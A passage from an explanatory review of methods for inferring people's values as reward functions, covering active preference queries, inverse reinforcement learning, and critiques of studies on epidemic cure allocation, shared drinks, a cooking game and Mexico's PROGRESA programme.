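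Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this measure. If the two options are identical, the respondent picks each with a probability of 0.5, so either answer removes half the volume. No question with two options can remove more on average, so an uninformative question gets the highest possible score. In the epidemic, AAB and BAA cause the same problem because their undiscounted returns are always equal, even though the plans differ. Either answer halves the probability of every hypothesis, and rescaling then restores the planner's original beliefs. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal works in practice because the search often stops at a local optimum, which can be a more informative question than the global optimum.

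They propose using mutual information instead, which measures how much the planner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function. Uncertainty about an answer is its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum covers the possible answers and p is the probability of each. The value of a question Q is then

I(Q) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w, c).

The first term is the planner's uncertainty about the respondent's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the planner knew the respondent's weights and thresholds, averaged over the combinations the planner considers possible. A good question is one that the respondent can answer confidently but whose answer the planner cannot predict.

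The table applies the formula to four questions, with even odds between hypotheses 1 and 2. The probabilities are for the first option in each question.

| Question | Probability if A's threshold is 0.4 | Probability if A has no threshold | Planner's uncertainty (bits) | Respondent's uncertainty (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAB or AAA, from (0, 0) | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
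| One phase for A or for B, from (0, 0) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| AAB or BAA, from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BBB or AAA, from (0.4, 0) | 0.998 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The second question provides no information because one phase brings A only to 0.2, which is below the threshold under either hypothesis. It would provide 0.16 bits if the planner were deciding between hypothesis 1 and the hypothesis of a low weight on A, because those two predict opposite answers. How informative a question is therefore depends on what the planner is still unsure about.

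The last question is nearly three times as informative as the first because it starts with A at 0.4. Under hypothesis 1, three more phases for A earn nothing and three for B earn 6. Under hypothesis 2, three phases for A earn 9. If the stakeholder picks AAB in the first question and BBB in the last, the probability of hypothesis 1 rises to 98.6%. Questions about a threshold are most informative when they start near its suspected value, so a planner who always started with nobody having the cure would learn little about the threshold. Chen and colleagues drew their questions from a set with mixed starting states.

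Bıyık and colleagues considered only linear reward functions, so they had only weights to learn. Chen and colleagues extended the calculation to weights and thresholds together, replacing the averages in the formula with sample averages.

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so all these methods choose one question at a time, without planning the later ones. Bıyık and colleagues prove that for mutual information, if the questions come from a finite set and sampling errors are ignored, about three times as many questions chosen this way are enough to obtain 95% of the information in the best possible sequence.

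They also tested whether the questions were easier for people to answer. Fifteen participants answered questions in two simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen them. Participants rated the mutual-information questions as easier, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour that resulted from them. The options were short movements that people could watch. Moral choices can be hard even when the plans are very different, and the formula accounts for this difficulty only when the model gives the plans similar scores.

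### When to stop

Each question takes a respondent's time and attention. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this from the value of each question and stop when every remaining question has a negative net value. In the small example, once the respondent has chosen AAB over AAA, the value of asking the same question again falls from 0.30 to 0.23 bits. If that were the only question available and the penalty were 0.25 bits, the planner would ask it once and stop.

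Bıyık and colleagues prove that it is optimal to stop when no single question is worth its cost, even though this rule ignores what later questions could reveal. A question cannot, on average, become more informative once the planner has heard other answers, so no series of questions would be worth its cost either. The proof doesn't set the cost, so a planner must decide how many bits of information justify a minute of someone's attention. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the cost on simulated users.

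Chen and colleagues stop after 20 questions for everyone. This is easier to run and gives all respondents the same workload, but some people's views are estimated less precisely than others'. Reporting the spread of each respondent's sample alongside the averages would show where the estimates are weak.

### What the size of the weights means

If the thresholds stay the same, the weights (1.5, 1), (15, 10) and (150, 100) rank all plans in the same order, but they give different probabilities that a person will choose the better plan. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, AAB scores 0.2, 2 and 20 points higher than AAA, so the predicted probabilities of choosing AAB are 55%, 88% and almost 100%. The ratio of the weights represents the person's priorities, and their overall size represents how consistently the person chooses the better plan.

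Some versions of the model separate the two by adding a "temperature" parameter, β, which multiplies every return. The choices alone cannot determine both β and the size of the weights, because a β of 10 with weights of 1.5 and 1 makes the same predictions as a β of 1 with weights of 15 and 10. A modeller has to fix one of them by convention, as Bıyık and colleagues did in their simulations by giving every weight vector a length of 1.

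A stakeholder's weights can therefore be small for reasons unrelated to how much they care. Someone who reads the questions carelessly gives less consistent answers, which shrinks the fitted weights. Someone with firm convictions also gets small weights if the features leave out what they care about, because their answers then look random. A planner who adds up several people's fitted rewards without rescaling them would give more influence to people whose answers are easier to predict with the model.

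The model also predicts that stakeholders choose less consistently when there are fewer doses. Suppose groups A and B have weights of 15 and 10, and a stakeholder chooses which group the next phase should serve. If a phase serves 20% of a group, the stakeholder picks A with a probability of 73%. If it serves only 2%, A's lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.1 and the probability falls to 52.5%. This is plausible for someone who weighs benefits, since less is at stake. But a stakeholder who puts A first on principle would answer both questions the same way, and a single set of weights would not fit both answers well.

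### Testing the method on simulated respondents

Before running their survey, Chen and colleagues checked whether the loop could recover reward functions they already knew. They built on the code in *APReL* and ran 20 simulated cases for 100 questions each, with different true weights and thresholds in each case. They compared the estimates with the true values by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. Every 20 questions, they also measured how well the estimates predicted preferences on 1,000 random questions.

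Both measures improved quickly at first, then more slowly from about 20 questions, and levelled off at about 40. Chen and colleagues judged the results at 20 reasonably good and stopped there because people's attention is limited. The simulations support this as a compromise, but they also show that more questions would have helped.

Cosine similarity suits weights better than thresholds because it ignores overall size, which affects the ranking of plans for thresholds but not for weights. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 have a similarity of 1 with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, because the proportions are the same. Yet with weights of 15 and 10, BBA beats AAB by 7 to 5 under the first pair, and AAB beats BBA by 8 to 7 under the second. A high score is also easy to get when all the numbers are positive. If the six true thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a planner who guessed the same threshold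 for every group would get an average similarity of nearly 0.9 without asking any questions.

Predictive accuracy avoids these problems, since wrong thresholds lead to wrong predictions. But in many random pairs one plan is clearly better, and even rough estimates are enough to identify it. Accuracy could be lower when a planner is choosing between the two or three best plans, where the comparisons are much closer.

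Chen and colleagues also used simulations to test a shortcut that spares respondents from waiting while the computer calculates the mutual information of every candidate question. They worked out possible sequences of up to ten questions in advance, as a tree. Everyone starts with the same question, and each answer leads down one of two branches to the next. A tree with ten levels has 1,023 questions, while one with 20 would have more than a million. The shortcut lowered performance by at most 0.05, a modest loss given that it removes the wait. In predictive accuracy, that would mean up to 50 more mistakes on the 1,000 test questions.

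These conditions favoured the method. The simulated respondents had exactly the kind of weights and thresholds that the planner was trying to estimate, and they made errors as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The results show that 20 answers can be enough to learn a useful approximation when the model is right. More questions would not help the planner account for concerns that the model leaves out, such as deaths.

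### What newer methods do differently

The basic loop has changed little since 2019, and Chen and colleagues kept it in their 2025 version of the study. Other researchers have changed what the planner learns, how it elicits preferences and what form the reward can take.

The *APReL* paper by Bıyık and colleagues describes methods that look for the best plan instead of the full reward function. These methods need fewer answers because they skip questions about differences that would not change the decision. For example, if serving caregivers first is best under every reward function consistent with the answers so far, the planner doesn't need to know whether veterans should come fifth or sixth. This suits a planner with one decision to make, but explaining the choice or reusing the reward function when the epidemic changes requires knowing more about the person's values.

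Batch methods choose several questions at once, so people wait less. The most informative questions tend to be nearly the same, and one answer would make the rest redundant, so the planner can draw up a longer list of informative questions and select a varied batch from it. Batching usually requires more answers in total, because the planner cannot adapt its questions until the batch is finished. The tree that Chen and colleagues use also avoids the wait, but it adapts to each answer.

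Respondents can also rank several plans, pick the best of a larger set or say that two plans are "about equal". In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) found that allowing "about equal" answers reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. In their version of the choice model, a parameter sets how large a difference in returns has to be before people notice it. With that parameter at 1, someone whose returns for two plans differ by one point picks the better plan 50% of the time, the worse plan 12% of the time and "about equal" 38% of the time. In a moral survey, this option would let people avoid choosing a plan when they have no preference, but it would not distinguish plans that are equally good from plans that a person cannot rank.

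Some methods first estimate the reward from demonstrations and then refine the estimate with comparisons. A hospital's past allocations might serve as demonstrations if the planner has reason to think they reflect the stakeholder's values. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that combining demonstrations with comparisons requires a single reward function that stays the same throughout. A stakeholder who changes their mind between the past decisions and the survey, or during the survey, would not meet that condition.

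More flexible reward functions avoid some of the restrictions of weights and thresholds. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit many smooth curves and estimates the uncertainty in each part of the fit. It is more flexible than a linear reward, which may be too rigid, and usually needs much less data than a neural network. A Gaussian process could represent the view that curing essential workers is worthwhile only once half of them can return to work. But the planner would lose the short list of weights and thresholds that makes the simpler form easy to check with the stakeholder.

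Recent work on moral judgments also tries to keep flexible models interpretable. *AllotNet* (2026) applies a mixture of experts, a model that combines several smaller ones, to judgments about who should receive humanitarian aid. Like Chen and colleagues in their simulations, the researchers validate the model on a synthetic population whose preferences they set, so they can compare the inferred preferences with the true ones.

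## What experiments with people have inferred

Researchers can compare an estimated reward with the one they gave a simulated respondent, but nobody knows a real person's true weights and thresholds. Researchers studying people therefore need another check and have to consider what else could explain the answers. Three studies of people who shared out benefits or help show how difficult this is.

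### Who came first in the imagined epidemic

Chen and colleagues recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and obtained 33 usable surveys. Each respondent answered 20 questions, for a total of 660 answers. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate a weight and a threshold for each of the six groups, then averaged the 33 sets of reward curves to give an overview. They say they do not endorse averaging as a way to combine moral views.

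When few people in any group had the cure, caregivers had the highest average reward. As larger shares of the groups were cured, the elderly and people who had followed public-health advice gained priority. Essential workers and the medically vulnerable followed much the same pattern as the elderly. Military personnel started slightly ahead of those two groups, then fell to last place.

Chen and colleagues claim no statistical significance for these patterns because the sample is small. They also compared the groups in pairs. Respondents split about equally between the elderly and the medically vulnerable at every cured level. Slightly more respondents favoured caregivers over essential workers until 40% of both groups had the cure, when essential workers moved slightly ahead. The compliant group was clearly ahead of the military throughout. With 33 respondents, a split at least as uneven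 as 22 to 11 would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the small margins are very weak evidence of a preference.

Some of the interpretations go beyond what the data support. Chen takes the even split between the elderly and the medically vulnerable as a sign that people may be indifferent to why someone is badly off. The same split would appear if half the respondents strongly favoured the elderly and the other half the medically vulnerable. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the military's early standing reflects a belief that restorative principles matter more while many people are at risk. But the compliant group, which also represents restorative principles, became more important as more people got the cure. Respondents seem more likely to have had separate views about veterans and compliant people than a single view about restoration.

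### Could fixed priorities explain the answers?

The average curves flatten as the cured share rises, but the fitted form produces that shape by itself unless some weights are negative. If the prior allows negative weights, someone who counts each cured veteran as a loss would have a curve that falls and then levels off. Enough such people could make the average curve bend the other way.

The reported changes in priority partly depend on the form too. In this model, a person with fixed priorities has a threshold of 1 for every group, since no group has had enough until all its members have the cure. But the estimated threshold is an average over all values that remain plausible, and none can exceed 1, so the estimate is always below 1. Suppose the planner initially treats every threshold between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and no question takes caregivers beyond a share of 0.6. The planner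 then cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.7 from a threshold of 1, and the estimate for caregivers cannot exceed 0.8, however firmly the respondent puts them first. Chen and colleagues used a mix of starting states, which should reduce this problem but doesn't remove it.

Errors in the estimated thresholds can create a change of priority that the respondent never expressed. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 12 and an estimated threshold of 0.5, while the elderly have a weight of 10 and an estimated threshold of 0.7. The caregivers' curve is higher at first, but the elderly's curve overtakes it at a share of 0.6. If both true thresholds are 1, the respondent would have put caregivers first throughout.

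Chen and colleagues also appear to rank the groups by the height of their curves, which measures the value of the cures a group has already received, but who should get the next dose depends on the slope. In the two-group example, with weights of 15 and 10 and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the next dose should go to B as soon as both shares reach 0.4. A planner who compared heights would favor A until both shares reached 0.6, because A's curve is higher up to that point.

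The natural comparison is a model fitted to the same answers with every threshold set to 1. If the model with free thresholds predicted new answers better, that would be evidence that priorities really change. The main paper reports no such comparison. Another useful baseline would be to simulate 33 respondents with fixed priorities, give them the same survey and count how many seem to change priorities.

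### What the written reasons add

The researchers used the respondents' written reasons as a stand-in for their true preferences. They identified the groups or principles that each person's reasons favoured and checked whether the fitted reward agreed. They report that it did, and call this their key finding. They also found that people's views varied widely. One respondent said they made a choice because it would cure many elderly and medically vulnerable people. Another wrote that the elderly had probably given society a great deal in the past but would give less than essential workers in the future.

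This check can catch some mistakes in the model, such as a fitted reward that favours veterans when the person kept writing about children who need their parents. But people wrote each reason to justify an answer that the researchers then used to fit the reward, so the reasons and the reward are not independent. Agreement between them doesn't show that the person would say the same next week or in a different epidemic. The comparison would also be more convincing if the readers had not already seen the fitted rewards and tried, for instance, to match 33 anonymous sets of reasons to 33 sets of curves.

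The reasons respondents gave contain the most direct evidence for changing priorities. According to Chen, some wrote that they favoured or opposed a plan because a group already had a relatively high share of cured members. That evidence doesn't depend on the shape of the reward function. Chen concludes that these respondents were implicitly using thresholds, but they could equally have wanted to keep the groups balanced, in which case their priorities would depend on how far behind the other groups were.

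Overlaps between groups also make it harder to infer what respondents care about. Several respondents wrote that they preferred a plan because it helped more than one group at once. The compliant group shares more members with the medically vulnerable than the essential workers do, so a respondent who cares mainly about vulnerable patients might choose a plan that serves compliant people. The model can allow for this because it counts every group whose share rises. But when two groups' shares tend to rise together, 20 answers provide little evidence of which group the respondent cared about.

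In their later working paper, which was under major revision at *Management Science* in September 2025, Chen and colleagues combine simulations with a human study of the same kind of epidemic. In the abstract, they are more cautious about the human study than about the simulations. They say the simulations demonstrate that the method is effective and valid, while the human study illustrates that researchers can use it to describe participants' moral judgments.

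### Choosing one drink for two guests

A planner who wants to know which general principle people follow can remove the named groups and vary only the benefits. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked Mechanical Turk participants to imagine that they managed a hotel and could serve one drink to a room with two guests. Each guest had scored four drinks, with higher numbers for more enjoyment. The participants made this choice for 20 different sets of scores. One set looked like this:

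| Drink | The two guests' scores | Total | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 and 2 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 10 |

Each drink is best under a different principle. Drink 1 suits someone who dislikes inequality, drink 2 suits maximin, drink 3 gives the highest total, and drink 4 suits "maximax", which aims to make one person as happy as possible. Most sets did not separate the principles this clearly, but in four of them every drink had the same total, and in another four every drink had the same lowest score.

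Gates and colleagues then used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from behaviour by assuming that people choose higher-reward options more often. Their reward was a weighted sum of four scores, each measuring how well a drink satisfied one of the principles. The weights had to be non-negative and sum to 1.

The first experiment had five versions. In the basic version, 36 people made choices as the manager. In three others, with 35, 35 and 34 people, the manager was a robot. The instructions described the guests as friends in one of these three and as strangers in another. In the last version, 33 people imagined that they were one of the two guests without knowing which.

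Maximin explained the choices best in the basic version and all three robot versions. It was the leading principle for 83% of people in the basic version and 63% to 83% in the robot versions. To test whether the weights could also predict new choices, Gates and colleagues estimated average weights from half the participants and half the questions, then predicted what the other participants chose in the other questions. The predictions were right 73% of the time in the basic version, compared with 25% for random guessing.

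People who imagined being one of the guests behaved somewhat differently, with maximin the leading principle for only 48% of them and maximax for 27%. Some explained their choices as a gamble or as a way of playing safe, while people in the other versions more often wrote about fairness. The difference between the five versions was not statistically significant. Even so, a planner has reason to be careful about asking people to imagine themselves as patients, since their answers may reflect their attitude to risk.

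When Gates and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everyone in the basic version, maximin received a weight of 1 and the other principles received 0. But people's choices also produced much higher totals and smaller inequalities than random choices would have, so the weights don't show that people ignored the total. The extreme result is probably due in part to the rule that the weights must add up to 1, which also limits how consistent the model's predicted choices can be. With all the weight on maximin, for example, the model gives drink 2 in the table a probability of only 33%. Under this limit, the best fit tends to put nearly all the weight on whichever principle has the largest average lead.

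### Do people judge each step or the whole sequence?

In the second experiment, 24 people served two drinks in a row to the same guests, and 21 people served three. The scores stayed the same from one serving to the next. Participants could see how many drinks they would serve and could go back to change a choice.

The table above shows why repetition matters. Someone who applies maximin to each serving picks drink 2 twice, which gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Someone who applies it to the whole sequence serves drinks 3 and 4 once each, although each serving looks unfair when judged alone. Guest A then gets 4 + 12 = 16 and guest B gets 11 + 2 = 13, so the worse-off guest has 13 instead of 10.

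Gates and colleagues analysed the choices in two ways. They first treated each serving as a separate decision between four drinks. They then treated the whole sequence as one decision between all possible combinations of drinks (10 for two servings, 20 for three) and applied the principles to the guests' totals. With two servings, maximin was the leading principle for 87% of people in the analysis of totals, but for only 58% on the first serving and 46% on the second when each was analysed separately. With three servings, it was the leading principle for 71% of people using totals and for between 38% and 62% on single servings. The researchers concluded that people mostly keep a running total but also pay some attention to fairness at each step.

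The predictions support this conclusion more strongly for two servings than for three. With two servings, the model based on totals predicted the right combination 39% of the time. The model based on single servings predicted each drink correctly 47% of the time, so it would get both right about 22% of the time if its successes were independent. With three servings, the model based on totals was right only 11% of the time, and the same rough calculation gives about 10% for the other model.

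One possible reason is that adding up three rounds of scores in your head is hard. In the third experiment, Gates and colleagues did the arithmetic for the participants, showing 31 people the combined scores from two servings and 29 people those from three, as a single choice between six options. Maximin was now the leading principle for 90% of the first group and 83% of the second, and the model predicted 72% and 61% of their new choices, compared with 17% for guessing. People therefore seem to favour the worse-off guest's total when they can see it. But these participants didn't face a sequence of choices, so the experiment can't show that they would have added up the scores themselves.

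This suggests that how a survey presents the plans could change the inferred reward. Respondents may accept a plan that neglects one group for a month if they see only the final totals, but object if they read about each month in turn. Gates and colleagues did not study the order of the servings. Their analysis treats drink 3 followed by drink 4 as the same choice as the reverse, so it has no bearing on whether AAB is fairer than BAA.

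It is also unclear how far the preference for maximin extends beyond drinks. The guests had no needs and had done nothing to deserve better treatment, and there were only two of them. Gates and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel in which people divided fruit between two recipients. When the recipients needed the fruit for their health, 82% of people chose the maximin division, compared with 28% when it was only a matter of taste. Maximin might therefore be more popular in an epidemic than in a hotel, but a planner in an epidemic also has to consider the claims of particular groups, which the drinks experiment was designed to exclude.

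### Learning altruism from a cooking game

People may behave differently when helping others means giving something up. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) inferred rewards from how people played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to be more altruistic.

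Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen and have 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as they can. Each soup needs three onions and earns its chef 10 points. The chef on the left has a shorter walk to the onions than the chef on the right. The left chef can help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this leaves less time for their own soups. Participants played on the left in the first and third rounds and on the right in the second. They did not know that the other chef was a computer program.

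In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, respectively).

The groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues estimated that the effect of gender was twice as large as the difference between the two cultural groups. If so, the larger proportion of men among the Latino participants could account for a third to a half of the raw difference. The difference was still significant after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. However, they trained the reward functions on behaviour that was not corrected for these factors,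 so the inferred "cultural" values partly reflect the mix of people who signed up.

To learn the rewards, Oliveira and colleagues used 2,958 onion deliveries from the first round. In 476 of them, the participant gave the onion away. A neural network learned a reward from features such as the chef's position, whether there were onions in the pot and whether the other chef had an onion. The researchers trained it separately on the deliveries of each cultural group, on the shared onions alone and on the unshared onions alone. These are the values they carried over to a new task:

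| Training data | Reward when the other chef has an onion | Reward for onions in one's own pot |
|---|---|---|
| Only unshared onions | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Only shared onions | 1 | 1 |

Each row contains one reward for a whole set of deliveries, so it doesn't describe any particular person. A group in which everyone shares occasionally could produce much the same reward as a group in which a few people share all the time.

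### Does the inferred altruism transfer?

Oliveira and colleagues first applied the learned rewards to six new kitchen layouts, without further training. In every layout, the reward learned from Latino participants valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the reward learned from White participants did. No people played in the new kitchens, so these results could not be compared with human behaviour there.

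The second test used a different task, in which one simulated agent starts with 5 units of money and another starts with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units at every step. The first agent earns 5, 10 or 15 units every 6 to 10 steps, while the other earns only 2. The first agent therefore earns an average of about 1.25 units per step, barely more than the 1.2 it loses. The other earns about 0.25 per step and runs out of money unless it gets help. At each step, the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit.

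To transfer the rewards, the researchers translated the game's features by hand. "The other chef has an onion" became "the other agent has money", and "onions in my pot" became "I have money". They kept the learned values and added a penalty for running out of money. The agent with the reward learned from Latino participants donated more often than the agent with the reward learned from White participants.

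This result shows that a learning algorithm can find a policy that fits the reward it receives, but it is much weaker evidence that the reward captures a cultural value. An agent that gets 0.27 for keeping someone else out of poverty has a larger incentive to donate than one that gets 0.08, so the result was largely predictable once the researchers had translated the features. The translation is also debatable, since onions in a pot are progress towards a soup, which is not quite the same as money someone already has. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether Latino and White people differ in the donation task, and add that the agents would be culturally misaligned if people behaved differently from them.

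In the second round of the cooking game, the researchers randomly assigned half the participants to a program that gave them onions and the other half to a program that never did. People who had received help shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. A reward function trained on the third round would therefore probably make the helped participants look more altruistic than they had minutes earlier. Because none of the features records whether a person has received help, the change can appear only as a change in values. If the features included past help, the reward function could represent a steady principle of returning favours.

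Participants received a fixed payment of two dollars however many soups they made, so helping lowered their score but not their pay. The researchers did not ask why people shared, and some may have done it out of curiosity or because the other chef kept signalling for help. Sharing an onion also differs from judging an allocation, because the person deciding whether to share is one of the people who benefit. Someone may give very little in a game and still believe a planner should put the worst-off first.

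### What each design can establish

The studies differ in whose reward they infer and in how they check it.

| Study | Choices used | Reward fitted to | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 660 comparisons by 33 people | Each person | Written reasons |
| Gates and colleagues, first experiment | 3,460 choices by 173 people | Each person, and everyone in a version together | Predictions for other people and questions |
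| Oliveira and colleagues | 2,958 deliveries by 300 people | Each cultural group | Behaviour of simulated agents |

Gates and colleagues have the best evidence that their reward describes how people choose, because they compared rival principles and predicted choices they had not used for fitting. Their finding covers anonymous recipients with modest differences in enjoyment, so a planner can't use it to decide whether caregivers should come before veterans.

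Of the three, only the epidemic survey covered such claims. It provides good evidence that people disagree about them, and the written reasons provide some evidence that people consider how much a group has already received. To establish how many people change their priorities, and at what point, Chen and colleagues would need more respondents and a comparison with fixed priorities.

In the cooking game, the most reliable result concerns the help that people received, because it was assigned at random. The difference between the cultural groups could have causes other than culture, since group membership was not random, and the learned rewards reflect whatever caused it. The study does show that IRL can recover a difference in average behaviour between two groups of people.

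None of the three studies shows whether people care who has to wait. Chen and colleagues fixed the effect of order when they chose the discount factor, Gates and colleagues ignored the order of the drinks, and the features in the cooking game don't record earlier rounds. Researchers could test whether order matters to people by surveying them about pairs such as AAB and BAA, with the same number of deaths under both plans, so that respondents judge only the order.

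## Inferring a reward from past allocation decisions

Hospitals, charities and governments keep records of whom they served, and those decisions had real consequences, unlike answers to a survey. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the general task of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Gates et al. and Oliveira et al. applied IRL to choices people made in experiments. Applying it to an institution's records produces a set of priorities under which the decisions would have made sense, though possibly nobody at the institution ever held them.

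### What the modeller has to know

A modeller can infer little about a hospital's priorities from a list of the patients who got a bed. The modeller also has to know who else was waiting and in what condition (the states), whom the hospital could have admitted instead (the options), how many beds it had (the budget), and how admission would have affected each patient (the effects). The effects are usually the hardest to find out, because nobody observes how an untreated patient would have fared with treatment.

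A modeller who is wrong about which options were available can mistake a constraint for a moral preference. For example, if a ward is licensed only for adults, its records will contain no children, and a modeller who doesn't know about the licence will infer that the hospital gives children a weight near zero.

The modeller must also assume that the planner was pursuing some aim and mostly chose well. If the modeller assumed that every choice was optimal, a single mistake would rule out the planner's true reward function. Even that assumption would not identify a single reward function, because a reward of zero for everything makes every decision optimal.

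### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that planners choose better trajectories more often. They describe each trajectory by the totals of its features, such as the number of beds that went to each group, and look for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average totals match the recorded ones. Many distributions do. They pick the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the match allows and so adds no preference that the records don't support. In a deterministic model, the result is

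P(τ | w) = exp G(τ) / Σ exp G(τ′),

where the sum covers every trajectory that the planner could have followed from the same start. With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from the survey.

In the small epidemic example, with weights of 15 and 10 and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the three plans that give A two phases and B one each score 8. The formula gives each a probability of 23%. The three plans that give B two phases score 7 and get 8% each, while AAA and BBB score 6 and get 3% each.

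To fit the weights, the modeller starts with a guess and compares the totals it predicts with the recorded ones. If the hospital gave A more beds than the guess predicts, the modeller raises the weight on A, and repeats the comparison until the totals match. Suppose one patient from A and one from B compete for a single bed each week, and A's patient gets it 73% of the time. The fitted reward for choosing A is then 1 point higher than the reward for choosing B.

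Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route covered 79% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72% when the prediction was always the fastest route. Taxi drivers face similar choices every day and soon find out when they choose badly. The assumption of near-optimal choice is harder to defend for a ministry that designs a benefit programme once, because it gets far less practice.

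Allocation also involves more luck than driving. Ziebart and colleagues keep the calculation manageable when outcomes are uncertain by assuming that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Suppose one plan is certain to score 6 and another has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0. The gamble has the lower expected score, 5, but their approximation predicts that planners will choose it 96% of the time, because the exponential of 10 is so much larger than the exponential of 6. Applying the approximation to a cautious planner's records would give the wrong weights.

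Comparing actions by their expected return avoids this error, but Ziebart and colleagues point out that it can give equally good routes different probabilities. If three routes are equally good and two of them share a first step, the third route gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each.

### Mistaking benefit for moral weight

Suppose a dose raises the chance of survival by 0.1 for a member of A and by 0.3 for a member of B, and the planner is indifferent between treating one or the other. This looks like equal concern. But if the reward for a dose is the weight on the recipient's survival multiplied by the benefit, indifference means that

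w_A × 0.1 = w_B × 0.3,

so A's weight is three times B's. The planner is giving up three units of benefit to B for each unit to A.

| What the planner does | Conclusion if benefits are ignored | Conclusion if benefits are counted |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | A's weight is higher | A's weight is more than three times B's |
| Is indifferent | The weights are equal | A's weight is three times B's |
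| Chooses B | B's weight is higher | A's weight is less than three times B's |

The last row is the easiest to misread. A planner who always treats B's members first might value the survival of A's members twice as much as that of B's, but treat B first because doses do more good there.

The conclusion also depends on how the modeller measures benefit. If survivors live another 30 years on average in A and another 10 in B, a dose adds three expected years of life in either group, so the indifferent planner gives equal weight to a year of anyone's life. If the planner wrongly believed that the dose worked equally well in both groups, the threefold weight reflects a medical mistake.

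### What Mexico's poverty score implied

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, distinguished how much a real programme benefited households from how much weight it gave them. PROGRESA, which the Mexican government launched in 1997, paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about 20 dollars at the time. Administrators ranked households within poor communities by a score designed to predict poverty from characteristics such as household structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing. The government randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000, so researchers could measure the effects of the payments.

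On average, it raised monthly consumption by about 16% and reduced sickness by 0.165 days per young child, with little effect on school attendance. Björkegren and colleagues then estimated how these effects varied with household characteristics. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

Next, they looked for the values that would best explain the ranking. They wrote the worth of enrolling household i as

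ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (Σⱼ bⱼΔvᵢⱼ + a).

Here Δvᵢⱼ is the estimated effect on outcome j, bⱼ is the value of that outcome, and a is the value of giving the transfer regardless of its effects. The welfare weight w depends on xᵢ, five characteristics of the household.

The likelihood treats the ranking as a series of choices. The policy picks the top household from the whole list, then the next from those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking household i is exp(ΔSᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(ΔSⱼ) over every household j still on the list. If three households have ΔS values of 3, 2 and 1, the policy picks the best first with 67% probability and then the second-best with 73% probability, so the order 3, 2, 1 has a probability of 49%. Björkegren and colleagues applied this likelihood to 7,767 households.

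The table compares the score's ranking of households with the welfare weights that the ranking implies. The figures are logarithms, so 0 means no effect, 0.606 means multiplying by 1.83 and −0.174 means multiplying by 0.84.

| Characteristic | Effect on priority | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.606 | −0.174 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 |
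| Each year of the household head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Head completed middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

Four of the five characteristics keep their sign, but the sign for indigenous households becomes negative, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.225 to −0.042. The score moved indigenous households up the list, but by less than their larger benefits would have justified. When Björkegren and colleagues recalculated the ranking with all households weighted equally, the effect of being indigenous on priority rose from 0.606 to 1.987.

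The reversal is fragile, because the implied weight turns positive if the modeller measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or uses only who was eligible and ignores the order of the list. In both cases the weight is still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. The finding that the ranking exaggerates how much the programme favoured indigenous households is therefore well supported, but the evidence that the programme valued them less than others is weaker.

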